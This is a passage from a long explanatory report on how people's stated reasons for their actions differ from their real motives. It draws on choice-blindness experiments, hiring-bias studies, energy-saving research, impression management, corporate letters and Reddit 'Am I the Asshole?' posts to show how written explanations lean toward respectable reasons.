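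Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. One participant reacted to a picture with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway.

In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, as in the original studies. They pointed out 60 percent of the swaps, but in a later memory test they identified only 29 percent of the rest. Poor memory for faces probably lowered that figure, since they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had mentioned aloud. The test can also make the figure too high, because someone who has just learned about the trick can look at a pair and work out that she would never have chosen the picture she remembers explaining.

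The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. On average, pupils widened more after a swap than after a real choice, even when the participant reported nothing. In the first experiment, the researchers found no clear widening after swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, but they had usable recordings of only 16 of these, from 11 people. In the second experiment, they did find widening after such swaps.

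However, a wider pupil does not prove that someone knew about the swap. Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier found that pupils widened after unreported swaps, and they interpreted this as mental effort without awareness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* calls its evidence of hidden detection conclusive. That seems fair for the colour photographs, mainly because of the memory test, but too strong for faces. The conclusion also may not apply fully to the original card trick, where participants reported far fewer swaps. Blaming a computer for showing the wrong picture is much easier than doubting a card you have just watched someone slide across the table.

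Whether people report a swap also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a computer version of the face task with a fake error message. An actor playing the researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44 percent of participants who had seen the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 percent of those who had seen the competent one. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

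Two further experiments changed expectations beforehand, through gossip in the waiting room or an online welcome message. Both found a difference at the first swap that faded in later ones. People who expected incompetence were also slightly more likely to disown choices they really had made, which suggests that they had become more willing to report errors, not just better at spotting them. Even with an apparently incompetent experimenter, participants reported fewer than half of the swaps.

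### Or do they change their minds?

Another possibility is that people come to prefer the new option. The philosopher Dominic Lopes argued in 2014 that participants who believe they chose a face form a real preference for it. Their reasons would then be honest descriptions of what they like now. Someone who convincingly praises the cinnamon-apple jam may be right about her own taste, even though she picked grapefruit a minute ago.

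Some of the remarks in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* fit this account, since it is easier to change your mind when you hardly had a preference. Participants who did not report a swap sometimes said that the pictures were very similar or that the decision had been 50:50, and people were less likely to report a swap when they had felt unsure of their choice.

Even on this account, "I chose her because of her dark hair" is false, though "I like her dark hair" may be true after the swap. A reader would learn about the speaker's current taste but be misled about the earlier choice.

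Suppose a woman gives £20 to a children's hospital through an office collection. The organiser mistakenly thanks her for supporting a hospice and asks why she chose it, and she says that hospices do wonderful work. She may have forgotten which charity she picked, in which case she is confabulating. She may have noticed the mistake and decided not to embarrass him, which is impression management. Or she may have warmed to hospices as he spoke. Each explanation would imply something very different about how well she knows herself, but if the organiser posts her answer on the fundraising page, the text is the same in every case. Critics may therefore be right that choice blindness is often a social effect and not a failure of introspection, though that would not make the written record any more accurate.

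### When an invented reason becomes a real one

A post-hoc justification comes too late to cause the act it explains, but it can help cause later ones.

After a swap, people who choose again between the same two faces tend to pick the one the experimenter gave them, although not every study has found this. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect with political opinions. They altered some of the participants' answers to a questionnaire, and participants failed to correct about half of the changes. Some participants only had to acknowledge the altered answer, while others had to explain it. Participants' opinions moved towards the answers they had accepted, and the shift was still present a week later. It was much larger among those who had explained the altered answer, which suggests that explaining a view you never held can help you adopt it.

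A mistaken belief about your own choice can also turn you against something you wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. The rejection also changed their later preferences.

One explanation, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance theory, is that people like their beliefs and actions to be consistent. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) turns this into an economic model, in which a person looks back at what she did and replaces her original motives with ones that justify it. An observer who believed her justification would be wrong about why she made her first choice, but might correctly predict her next one if she acts on her new motives.

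Justifications can also affect the people who hear them. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the *social intuitionist model* of moral judgement. Suppose a man hears that a colleague refused to contribute to a collection. According to the model, he immediately feels that this was mean, and only then looks for arguments to support the feeling. If he tells a friend that everybody else managed to give something, this may change how she feels about refusing, and her next judgement starts from that feeling. In Haidt's model, people often change each other's first reactions this way but seldom change their own by reasoning.

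Haidt's best-known evidence that the feeling comes first is *moral dumbfounding*, as he called it. People read a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, with no apparent harm. Many call this wrong, run out of reasons that fit the story, and still call it wrong. This supports the claim that their reasons did not produce the judgement, but it is not evidence that reasons go on to influence listeners.

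*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different way to see justifications, in which they could become a cause of behaviour. It describes people as if each had a language model in their head that works out what to do by predicting what would be fitting in the situation. Its predictions draw on what the person has seen and heard, including other people's justifications. A woman who hears an excuse and sees everyone accept it has learned something about what she may do herself.

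One of their examples is about charity. Someone feels that she ought to give money to relieve poverty in a distant country, then considers that much wealthier people do not give, and decides that she has no obligation. She may have got this argument from a colleague who invented it after refusing to give for some other reason. In that case, his post-hoc justification would be a motive for her.

Leibo and colleagues expect arguments like this to work mainly on rules that people can put into words, such as a duty to give. They think moral reactions that people cannot put into words, as in the case of the brother and sister, mostly resist argument. Which arguments spread also depends on the audience. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the theory, defines being rational as meeting a community's standards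 of justification, which vary between cultures and even between academic disciplines. Both papers propose a theory without testing it experimentally, so how often invented reasons become motives in ordinary life remains unknown.

If readers often adopt the false explanations they read as their own reasons, those explanations are more useful for predicting people than they first appear. Suppose a woman gave £20 to a workplace collection only because her colleague was standing at her desk, and then wrote that she gave because every child deserves the best care. A new employee reads her account, comes to see the collection as a matter of children's care, and gives the following year partly for that reason. A language model that had learned from the account to predict that people give out of concern for children would be wrong about the woman and partly right about the new employee.

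## Why stated reasons lean toward the respectable

People can be wrong about their motives without flattering themselves. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings had nothing to hide, and the students who named Tide gained nothing by saying that their mothers used it. A mistake can even make someone look worse. The woman who gave £20 to the children's hospital might have acted from sympathy but guessed that it was habit. If such mistakes made people look better as often as worse, someone who read thousands of explanations would get an imprecise picture of human motives, but not a flattering one.

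A *respectable reason* is one that the intended audience approves of. For someone explaining a hiring decision to colleagues, "more experience" is respectable and "he's a man" is not. To find out whether explanations lean toward respectable reasons, researchers need situations where they know people were influenced by something those people would rather not admit, and where a respectable reason is also available.

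### Hiring the man for whatever he is good at

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reported six studies of how people justify biased choices. In one of them, described by Payne and Cameron (2015) in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, participants read résumés for a job as a construction foreman. Two candidates stood out. One had more education than experience, and the other had the reverse. The researchers randomly made one a man and the other a woman.

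Among participants who saw only the candidates' initials, 76 percent preferred the better-educated one. That share was 75 percent when the better-educated candidate was identified as a man, but only 43 percent when the candidate was identified as a woman. The reasons participants gave followed the same pattern. About half ranked education above experience when they saw only initials or when the man was better educated, but 22 percent did so when the woman was.

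A shared belief about what foremen need can't explain this, because it would have produced the same ranking in every group. Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 28 in every 100 participants would have ranked the two qualifications differently if the man and the woman had swapped résumés. No single answer shows whether the person who gave it was one of them, because experience is a sensible thing to want in a foreman, and some of the people who cited it would have hired the more experienced candidate of either sex.

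People also give respectable reasons when the bias runs the other way. In a study of college admissions from the same series, Princeton students tended to prefer a Black applicant to a white one with the same test scores. They justified this by giving more weight to grades or the number of advanced courses, whichever favoured the Black applicant. Many of these students would presumably have been willing to defend affirmative action in a debate, but they explained this choice as a matter of academic merit.

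In 2005 Uhlmann and Cohen found a similar pattern when participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief. One finalist was well educated and the other was streetwise, and participants favoured the man whichever profile he had. On an 11-point scale, they rated the importance of education at about 8.3 when the man was the educated one and about 7.1 when he wasn't. They even gave more weight to having children when the man had them. *Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* (Kang and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment as evidence that people adjust their idea of merit to fit the candidate they like.

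Uhlmann and Cohen also had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before seeing the candidates, and the preference for the man disappeared. This suggests that the stated reason sometimes helped cause the choice. Some participants may have warmed to the man, felt that his strengths were just what the job needed, and chosen him for them. Their explanation would then mislead only by leaving out why those strengths seemed so important.

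These experiments used invented candidates, and evaluators today might not favour the man. But the bias also appears outside the laboratory. Kang and colleagues cite a summary of studies in which applicants who differed only in a trait such as race or sex applied for real jobs. Employers typically treated the disadvantaged group worse in 20 to 40 percent of cases. Those studies did not measure how employers explained their decisions, so the evidence of shifting reasons comes mainly from the laboratory.

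### A film as an excuse

A respectable reason can also make people more willing to act on a motive they would not admit. In 1979 Melvin Snyder and colleagues let people choose which of two screens to watch a film on. Someone was already sitting at each screen, and one of the two appeared to have a physical disability. When both screens showed the same film, 58 percent of participants sat with the disabled person, compared with 17 percent when the films were different.

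With two films to choose from, anyone could avoid the disabled person and seem to be choosing a film. The researchers varied which film went with which person, so a general preference for one film cannot explain the drop. The groups were small, but a second experiment in the same paper found the same pattern. A 1983 follow-up used the method to study a different awkward motive and found that men were more likely to sit with an attractive woman when she was watching a different film.

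Nobody in these experiments had to lie. A man who moved away from the disabled person could say he liked the look of the other film, and he might be right. But this excuse was most believable in the condition where people most often avoided the disabled person. A reader who judged explanations by their plausibility would therefore trust this one just when it was most likely to conceal another motive.

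Jurors may behave similarly. Kang and colleagues cite a review of 34 mock-jury experiments, with 7,397 participants, that found a small average bias in verdicts against defendants of another race. Many experiments have found the bias when the case had no obvious racial element, but little or none when race was clearly an issue. The psychologists Sommers and Ellsworth think an obvious racial element reminds jurors to examine their own assumptions.

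If so, the audience's disapproval sometimes changes what people do as well as how they explain it. A juror in a racially charged case who says "I went by the evidence" may be telling the truth, because she took care to follow the evidence. The same words are less reliable from a juror in an ordinary burglary trial, where nobody has thought about race.

### Saving energy because the neighbours do

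Copying other people is much less embarrassing than discrimination, and far more common. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, studied copying in two ways, starting with a telephone survey of 810 Californians about saving energy at home. Respondents rated the importance of four reasons for doing so, from 1 to 4. They also said how often they tried to save energy, how often they thought their neighbours did, and how much they thought saving energy helped the environment, society and their own finances.

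| Reason for saving energy | Average importance people gave it | Correlation between the related belief and their own reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| It protects the environment | 3.41 | 0.06 |
| It benefits society | 3.17 | 0.23 |
| It saves money | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Many other people are doing it | 2.93 | 0.45 |

People rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy, but their beliefs about their neighbours were the best predictor of their own effort. The mismatch looks striking, but there are innocent explanations for part of it. People who save energy may assume that everyone else does too. They also rated their own efforts and their neighbours' on the same scale, from "never" to "almost always", which could have raised the correlation. And if nearly everyone believes that saving energy helps the environment, that belief can't predict who saves more,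 even if it motivates all of them.

The stated reasons did have some predictive value. In an analysis that included all the factors, people who rated the environment or money as more important also reported more effort, though beliefs about what other people did were a stronger predictor than either. Most importantly, the survey recorded what people said about their effort, not how much electricity they used.

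Nolan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in San Marcos, California, and read the electricity meters. They left door hangers suggesting ways to save energy, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. Each household received only one type of message, chosen at random. It appealed to the environment, the good of society, saving money or what the neighbours were doing, or it gave the tip without a reason. The message about neighbours included, for example, the fact that 77 percent of San Marcos residents often used fans to keep cool in summer.

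The researchers had usable meter readings for 271 households that remembered reading the messages. Over the first month, those that had read about their neighbours used an average of 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, about 8 percent less than the 14.17 used by the others. By the following month the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Only 46 households were in the neighbour group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

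When interviewers asked at the door how much the messages had motivated them, people who had read about their neighbours gave the lowest average rating, 1.76 out of 4. People who had read about the environment gave the highest, 2.07, although that message had not reduced their electricity use compared with the tip alone. The differences in ratings were modest, and the neighbour message scored clearly below the environmental one but not reliably below the appeal to money or the tip alone.

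Smith and Miller's objection to the job-applicant experiment applies here too, because each household saw only one type of message. A family might know that the message influenced them and still not know that it influenced them more than a message about the environment would have.

Later research supports the effect on behaviour, but not the claim that people overlook it. In 2011 the economist Hunt Allcott analysed trials involving about 600,000 American households, some of which received regular letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The letters, which also contained advice, reduced energy use by about 2 percent on average.

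Nolan and colleagues think people didn't notice their neighbours' influence and answered from common beliefs about what ought to motivate someone to save energy. But some people may have known they were copying their neighbours and preferred not to say so to an interviewer on their doorstep.

### Fooling other people and fooling oneself

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued that it has two sources: impression management, in which people deliberately present themselves well, and self-deception, in which they sincerely hold too favourable a view of themselves. When he compared public with anonymous answers, scores for impression management changed more than scores for self-deception.

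Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, reviewed research on when people try to control how others see them. People try harder when more people are likely to see their behavior, when they depend on the audience for something, and when they expect to meet the audience again. They also try harder when the reward is scarce or valuable, or when they think others see them less favorably than they would like.

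Most of these conditions apply to the woman's comment on her colleague's fundraising page. The whole office can read it, she will see her coworkers tomorrow, and one of them may decide her next pay rise. Few of the conditions apply to what she tells her husband at dinner.

Leary and Kowalski distinguish the desire to make an impression from the choice of which impression to make. That choice depends on how people see themselves, who they would like to be, what their role requires, what their audience values and what it already thinks of them. A priest and a sales manager who donated for the same mixture of reasons might therefore describe their donations quite differently.

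The image is usually honest. Leary and Kowalski point out that most people believe lying is wrong, worry about being found out, and have some real qualities they are happy to show off. But honest people can still produce a misleading collection of reasons. Suppose 100 colleagues sponsor the run, each partly out of sympathy and partly because refusing would have been awkward. If each has room for only one reason and they all choose sympathy, every comment on the page will be true, but readers will learn nothing about the awkwardness.

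People may still favour respectable reasons when they write only for themselves. Leary and Kowalski note that people practise some forms of self-presentation so often that they do them without thinking, and that these habits can carry over into private settings. Someone who has spent years explaining her decisions to a board may explain them the same way in her diary. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people also confabulate when their reputation is hardly at stake.

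Some evidence suggests that people who give respectable reasons believe them. Payne and Cameron report that when people justified a biased choice in the way the foreman study describes, doing so impaired their memory of the criteria they had used. In another study by Norton and colleagues, students looked at two sample college applications and then ranked admissions criteria in general, without having to choose an applicant. When the Black applicant had the better grades, 77 percent ranked grades above the number of advanced courses, compared with 63 percent when the white applicant did. The students had no decision to defend, so a deliberate cover story seems unlikely, though some may still have wanted to avoid appearing to favour the white applicant.

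In 1997 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published an experiment that also gave people a chance to fool themselves. Participants had to divide two tasks, one attractive and one dull, between themselves and a stranger, and could flip a coin in private to decide fairly. Ten of the 20 flipped it. Nine of those ten gave themselves the attractive task, when a fair coin would have given it to about five. Those who flipped the coin also rated their decision as more moral than the other ten rated theirs.

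A participant who lost the toss could have cheated knowingly and then lied about it, or she could have decided that it was best of three or that she had never settled which side was hers. Either way, she would later write, "I flipped a coin." Even more than the hiring experiments, this one shows how a true statement can support a false impression, because she did flip the coin but the result did not decide who got the attractive task.

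Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether people are hiding a motive or are unaware of it. Kang and colleagues think the pattern among jurors fits unconscious bias better than concealed bias. But they concede that a juror who knew she was prejudiced would also be most careful when race was an obvious issue, because the other jurors would be watching for prejudice.

### The fake lie detector

In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a method for getting people to drop their public front. They called it the *bogus pipeline*, because it pretends to give the researcher a direct line to what someone really thinks. It works like this:

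1. The participant fills in a questionnaire, and the experimenter secretly obtains the answers.
2. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant's arm and explains that the machine can detect true opinions from tiny muscle signals.
3. The machine appears to prove this by correctly displaying some of the participant's earlier answers.
4. The experimenter hides the display, asks new questions and has the participant predict what the machine will show.

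Someone who believes the machine can reveal her real answer has little reason to lie, since the experimenter would know. An anonymous slip encourages honesty by removing the audience, while the machine keeps the audience but makes it seem impossible to fool.

Like the slip, the machine can expose impression management but not a sincere mistake, and a few participants might simply not believe in it.

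Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that people attached to the machine gave less socially desirable answers, on average, than people who were not. The effect was larger when the instructions told people to guess the machine's reading. Roese and Jamieson conclude that the bogus pipeline makes self-reports more truthful. Some participants may instead have reported what they feared the machine would show, which could make them look worse than they are.

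Smoking is a simple example because smokers know that they smoke. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, in which Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley combined several studies of self-reported smoking, found that more people described themselves as frequent smokers when they were attached to the machine. Self-deception is unlikely to explain this difference, so some smokers had presumably been hiding the habit from the researchers.

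People are less certain of their reasons than of whether they smoke. In 1981 Marc Riess and colleagues used the machine to study how people explain their results on a test. People tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck or a bad test. Those attached to the machine did this less than people who filled in an ordinary questionnaire, but they still did it. The flattering explanations seem to have been partly meant to impress others and partly sincere.

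The lean toward respectable motives in written accounts is harder to correct for if some of it is self-deception, because even the most candid writing will then lean the same way, though probably less. If it were all impression management, readers could get a reliable picture of people's motives from private letters and anonymous posts.

### When self-interest is the respectable reason

In the examples so far, people have mostly hidden an embarrassing motive behind a nobler or more businesslike one. In "The Norm of Self-Interest" (1999), the psychologist Dale Miller argued that people in countries like the United States often do the opposite, looking for selfish reasons to give for their generous acts. They learn that everyone acts out of self-interest, and come to treat this as a standard of sensible behaviour as well as a fact. Someone who helps when she has nothing to gain may then seem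 naive, meddlesome or suspiciously pious.

One of Miller's examples comes from the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, who interviewed Americans about their volunteer work. People who had done a lot for others often played down their compassion. They said volunteering gave them something to do or got them out of the house.

The interviews show that people give selfish reasons for generous acts, but these volunteers may have been describing their motives correctly. Volunteering does get people out of the house, and nobody ran a randomized experiment to test whether they would have volunteered without that benefit.

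An experiment by John Holmes, Dale Miller and Melvin Lerner (2002) gives better evidence. They asked some people for a donation to charity and offered others a candle in return for their money. People gave more when they got a candle if the charity served people in serious need, but the candle made much less difference when the need was slight. This suggests that people didn't give more just because they wanted the candle. Buying it seems to have let them act on their compassion without presenting themselves as compassionate.

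Buying the candle let people be kind without seeming soft, just as the choice of films in Snyder's experiment let people avoid someone without seeming unkind. Another possible explanation is that a purchase is a finished transaction, while someone who gives money outright may worry that she has marked herself as a donor and will soon get more requests. If so, the candle protected her from future demands more than from looking soft.

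Self-interest is not the respectable reason in every setting. If the Californians surveyed by Nolan and colleagues had followed a general norm of self-interest, they should have rated saving money as their top reason for conserving energy. They rated it third of four, below the environment and the good of society. They were talking to a stranger about energy conservation, and concern for the environment was the obvious answer. The same people might have stressed their bills to a neighbour who looked down on environmentalists.

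This fits Leary and Kowalski's account, in which the image people present depends on the audience's values. The account even covers people who make themselves look worse, such as a woman who pretends to be stupid to please a chauvinistic date. What counts as respectable therefore varies with the audience and can differ between kinds of document. The woman who gave £20 might write about children on the fundraising page, then tell a cynical friend she only gave to get the man away from her desk.

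A reader cannot correct for this lean by always assuming that the real motive is more selfish than the stated one. That assumption would be right about the evaluators who hired the man and cited his education, but wrong about a volunteer who cared deeply about the people she helped and said that volunteering got her out of the house.

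## How motives are described in different kinds of writing

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that each setting has its own *vocabulary of motives*, a stock of reasons that people there accept as an answer to "Why did you do that?" For example, a volunteer might tell a cynical friend that she only wanted to get out of the house, but she would probably not write that on an application to become a trustee of the charity.

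Mills used "motive" to mean what this report calls a stated reason. He thought it was a mistake to treat such reasons as reports of something inside the speaker, because listeners use them mainly to predict what the speaker will do next. For example, the colleagues who read that the woman cares about sick children will expect her to give again next year.

In one of Mills's examples, a labour leader says he acts to raise workers' living standards, and a businessman says he is lying and wants money for himself. Each accepts the reasons that his own circle accepts. In Mills's view, nobody can find a truer motive behind the words, because further questions only produce more words. This describes the position of a reader who has only documents, but it is too pessimistic in general, since the experiments with bell-ringers and electricity meters detected causes of people's behaviour without relying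 on their explanations.

Many written explanations respond to a complaint that the writer has received or expects. In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) divided such responses into excuses and justifications. Someone who makes an *excuse* admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Someone who offers a *justification* accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. A colleague who doesn't sponsor a fundraising run for a hospital might say that he left his wallet at home, which is an excuse, or that the hospital wastes its money, which is a justification. Either statement may be true and may be his real reason, so a justification in this sense is not always a post-hoc justification.

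The excuses that Scott and Lyman list include accidents, ignorance, bodily urges and blaming someone else. The justifications they list include claims that nobody was hurt, that the victim deserved it, that the critics are no better, or that loyalty required it. These categories cover much of what people write about quarrels, losses and resignations, but little of what people do on an ordinary day, because nobody asks them to explain routine acts such as buying a sandwich.

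### Letters to shareholders

The head of a listed company typically writes to its shareholders once a year about how the business has done. These shareholders can sell their shares or push for new management, so the writer has good reason to care about the impression the letter makes. Companies publish the letters in much the same form every year, which makes them easy to compare.

In 1983, James Bettman and Barton Weitz analysed the explanations in letters from 181 annual reports published in 1972 and 1974. Executives tended to credit good results to their own decisions and blame bad results on outside events, such as a weak economy. Tsang's *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (2002) found the same general pattern in letters from 208 annual reports published in Singapore in 1985 and 1994.

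Executives' one-sided accounts could come from what they know as well as from the more obvious motive, wanting to look good. Suppose a company opens ten shops and expects sales to rise. If sales do rise, the managers point to the shops, which they planned and watched closely. If sales fall, the plan can't explain it, so they look for a cause they hadn't planned for, such as a recession. Their account would then be one-sided even if they weren't trying to flatter themselves.

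Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. Bettman and Weitz's results were mixed. Tsang's data supported the explanation based on what managers know, as did a study of American utilities, *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991). But Barry Staw and colleagues (1983) and at least two later studies found evidence that executives were managing their image.

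The executives may also be right, since recessions do reduce sales. Counting explanations can't rule this out, but comparing them across years could help. If an airline blames a loss on more expensive fuel, it should give cheaper fuel some of the credit when profits recover. An airline that mentions fuel only in bad years misleads shareholders, whether or not its executives realize it.

Executives do not always blame outside events for bad results, however. Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied the reasons chief executives gave for their firms' results over 18 years and compared firms with stable and unstable performance. Executives at the unstable firms claimed more responsibility for both good and bad results, and seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. Salancik and Meindl think these executives had little control and wanted to look as if they had it. Investors may forgive a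 mistake that management promises to correct, but executives who say the market determines their results can't promise much. If they are right, some chief executives took the blame for losses they did not cause, and a reader who trusted every admission of fault would misjudge them.

### Scientists on paper and in conversation

Scientific papers have a stricter vocabulary for motives. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay compared biochemists' papers with what the same people told them in interviews. In their papers, the biochemists presented their conclusions as following from the evidence and hardly mentioned themselves. In the interviews, they also talked about hunches, friendships, rivalries and stubbornness.

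One paper, for example, introduced an idea as suggested by recent results from several laboratories. In an interview, a biochemist recalled first hearing the idea when an excited colleague pulled him out of a seminar and explained it in about half a minute. He said he was already predisposed to believe it, and the experiments to test it came afterwards.

Leaving out the seminar need not make the paper dishonest, because its readers want to know whether the idea is true, and the laboratory results bear on that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's terms, a paper gives reasons that justify a belief, which may differ from the reasons that led the author to it. But someone who read the paper as a record of how scientists come to believe things would be misled.

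The interviews are not a reliable standard either. A story about a breathless colleague suits a conversation, just as citations suit a paper, and Gilbert and Mulkay warned against treating one version as the truth behind the other. They also noticed that a biochemist usually explained his own view by the evidence, but a rival's mistake by prejudice, ambition or a forceful personality.

### The wronged party's version

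In most conflicts, both the offender and the victim can write about why the offender did it. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman, 1990), each participant wrote about a time when someone made them angry and a time when they made someone else angry. When they wrote as the offender, they usually presented the act as understandable and as a single episode that was now over. When they wrote as the victim, they tended to describe the act as arbitrary or senseless and to stress the lasting harm.

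The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the difference does not mean that offenders are less honest people. Baumeister and colleagues suggest how the difference could arise without anyone lying. A victim may put up with several annoyances in silence and then react to all of them at once. The offender knows only about the last one, and so thinks the reaction is excessive.

The two stories described different incidents, though. Asked for a time when they had angered someone, people may have picked one for which they had a good excuse. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same story, in which a student promises to help a roommate with coursework and then doesn't. Some participants identified with the student, some with the roommate, and others retold the story as outsiders. Compared with the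 outsiders, the other two groups changed the story to about the same extent, each in favour of their own character, although they had nothing to gain from it. Some may have been playing the part they were given, but real offenders and victims have much stronger reasons to distort a story.

Offenders' accounts can include the victim's feelings. In *Being hurt and hurting others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) asked 112 children and teenagers for one story about being hurt and one about hurting someone else. The average age was about 5 in the youngest group and 16 in the oldest. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed. When the children described hurting someone, they often switched between their own experience and that of the child they had hurt.

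People other than victims also attribute worse motives to someone than that person admits. In 1999 Chip Heath described a survey of prospective law students in which 64 percent said they wanted to study law because it interested them or appealed to them intellectually, but only 12 percent thought this was true of their peers. Most thought their peers were motivated by money. The students and their peers were much the same people, so the students must have been badly wrong about themselves, their peers, or both, but the survey can't establish which.

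Someone gossiping about the office collection might likewise say, "She only gave because the manager's name was on the list." But observers can also be kind. *Cooperative Accounts*, a sociological paper, describes how people offer explanations on an offender's behalf to avoid conflict and preserve a relationship. A colleague who says someone was rude because he had slept badly may be covering for him, and may know no more about the real cause than a hostile gossip.

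### Writing that admits to bad motives

Some writers accuse themselves of bad motives. In his *Confessions*, written around the year 400, Augustine recalls stealing pears with friends as a teenager. He says that he wasn't hungry, had better pears at home, and enjoyed doing wrong. He also says he would not have done it alone. Few people volunteer that others influenced them, and the Californians who explained why they saved energy rated the influence of others last among their reasons.

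But Augustine's reasons also suited his audience. His Christian readers saw an unsparing account of sin as a sign of sincerity, so a harmless explanation such as boredom would have served him less well.

A writer can confess to an act and still describe his motive favorably. In his *Confessions*, published in 1782, Jean-Jacques Rousseau admits that as a young servant he stole a ribbon and blamed a cook called Marion, who lost her position. He calls this a crime and says it tormented him for decades. But he says he named Marion because he was fond of her and she was on his mind.

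Novelists can describe motives that hardly anyone would admit to. At the start of Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886), officials learn that a colleague has died, and each thinks first about who will be promoted, which none of them would mention in a letter of condolence. The scene is limited evidence about real people because the officials are invented. It shows what Tolstoy believed about people like them, and perhaps what his readers found believable.

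### Asking strangers for a verdict

The best recent measurements of self-justification in ordinary writing come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict they were involved in and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 of these posts and 11 million comments in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They warn that the question may deter people who did something extreme or clearly wrong, so the forum probably misses many of the acts that people most want to hide.

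Anonymity makes it easier for people to be candid in these posts, but they still want something from their readers. Even so, they don't slant their stories enough to win every time. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) collected 22,795 posts in which the top-voted comment blamed one side. That comment cleared the writer in 59.7 percent of the posts and blamed the writer in 40.3 percent, so thousands of people gave strangers enough information to find them at fault. Nobody knows how many more writers the strangers would have blamed after hearing from the other side.

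Posts whose authors were blamed were worded slightly differently from the others. Their authors performed 50.2 percent of the actions described, compared with 48.2 percent in the other posts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the way people describe a situation seems to influence who gets the blame. But they concede that authors who feel guilty may write differently, and authors at fault may also have done more.

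In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) describe a test for language models. To build it, they had a model break 100 posts into separate pieces of information, typically eight per post. The model labelled each piece by its role in the story, using categories partly based on Scott and Lyman's, and by whether it made the author look better or worse. Background came first, and the author's own excuses and justifications tended to come late, making up 30 percent of the pieces in the last third of the posts' length.

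| Readers' verdict | Part of the post | Makes the author look better | Makes the author look worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author not at fault (86 posts) | First third | 54% | 4% |
| | Middle third | 66% | 18% |
| | Last third | 55% | 30% |
| Author at fault (14 posts) | First third | 29% | 26% |
| | Middle third | 41% | 47% |
| | Last third | 31% | 54% |

The remaining pieces were neutral. Authors whom readers blamed had themselves supplied much of the evidence against them, mostly towards the end of their posts. There were only 14 such authors, though, and the instructions to the model may have inflated the figures. Samanta and colleagues told the model to include at least one thing the author did and one thing the other side did, and to find something against the author in every post, even when the author was plainly not at fault.

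Some Reddit users keep defending themselves after others have judged their behaviour. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) examined users who had received unusually many negative judgements. Some replied to many comments, insisting that they had done nothing very wrong, which often drew more criticism. Others posted the same situation again, hoping for a better verdict. A few persistent users can therefore each contribute far more self-justifying text than someone who accepts the verdict and leaves.

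People may justify themselves and admit fault within a few lines. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots contacted users who had posted toxic comments. Some of the chatbots mentioned a removed comment and asked why the user thought they had written it. Many users replied that the other person had deserved it or that they had a right to free speech. One user said the comment was a response to a man's disgusting remarks, then admitted to having "said something I shouldn't have". The user admitted this just after the chatbot suggested more civil alternatives, and may have been reflecting or just being agreeable.

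None of these studies checked the posts against the events. In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) tried to identify narrators who mislead without meaning to. People with training in English literature read 817 first-person texts, including fiction, blog posts, hotel reviews and 112 posts from the forum. They looked for signs such as hedging, a defensive tone and contradictions, and their labels agreed well with each other.

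But the readers were judging how unreliable a writer sounds. The rules counted admitting bias or a poor memory as a sign of unreliability, so a smooth but mistaken writer could pass when a candid one failed. Hedging also did not reveal which explanations in the choice-blindness transcripts were false.

### The written record as a whole

Whether written reasons make people look better than they are depends on who is writing and in what kind of document. Fundraising pages would tend to describe kind motives, and complaints about former business partners would tend to describe unkind ones. No published study seems to have measured the overall effect across all kinds of writing. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much of each kind there is, how often its authors explain their own acts and other people's, and how far their explanations depart from motives measured in some other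 way. Campbell (1991), in *Reexamining Mills on Motive*, complained that sociologists had taken up Mills's interest in talk about motives but had never done the research on vocabularies that he proposed, which would have supplied part of the answer.

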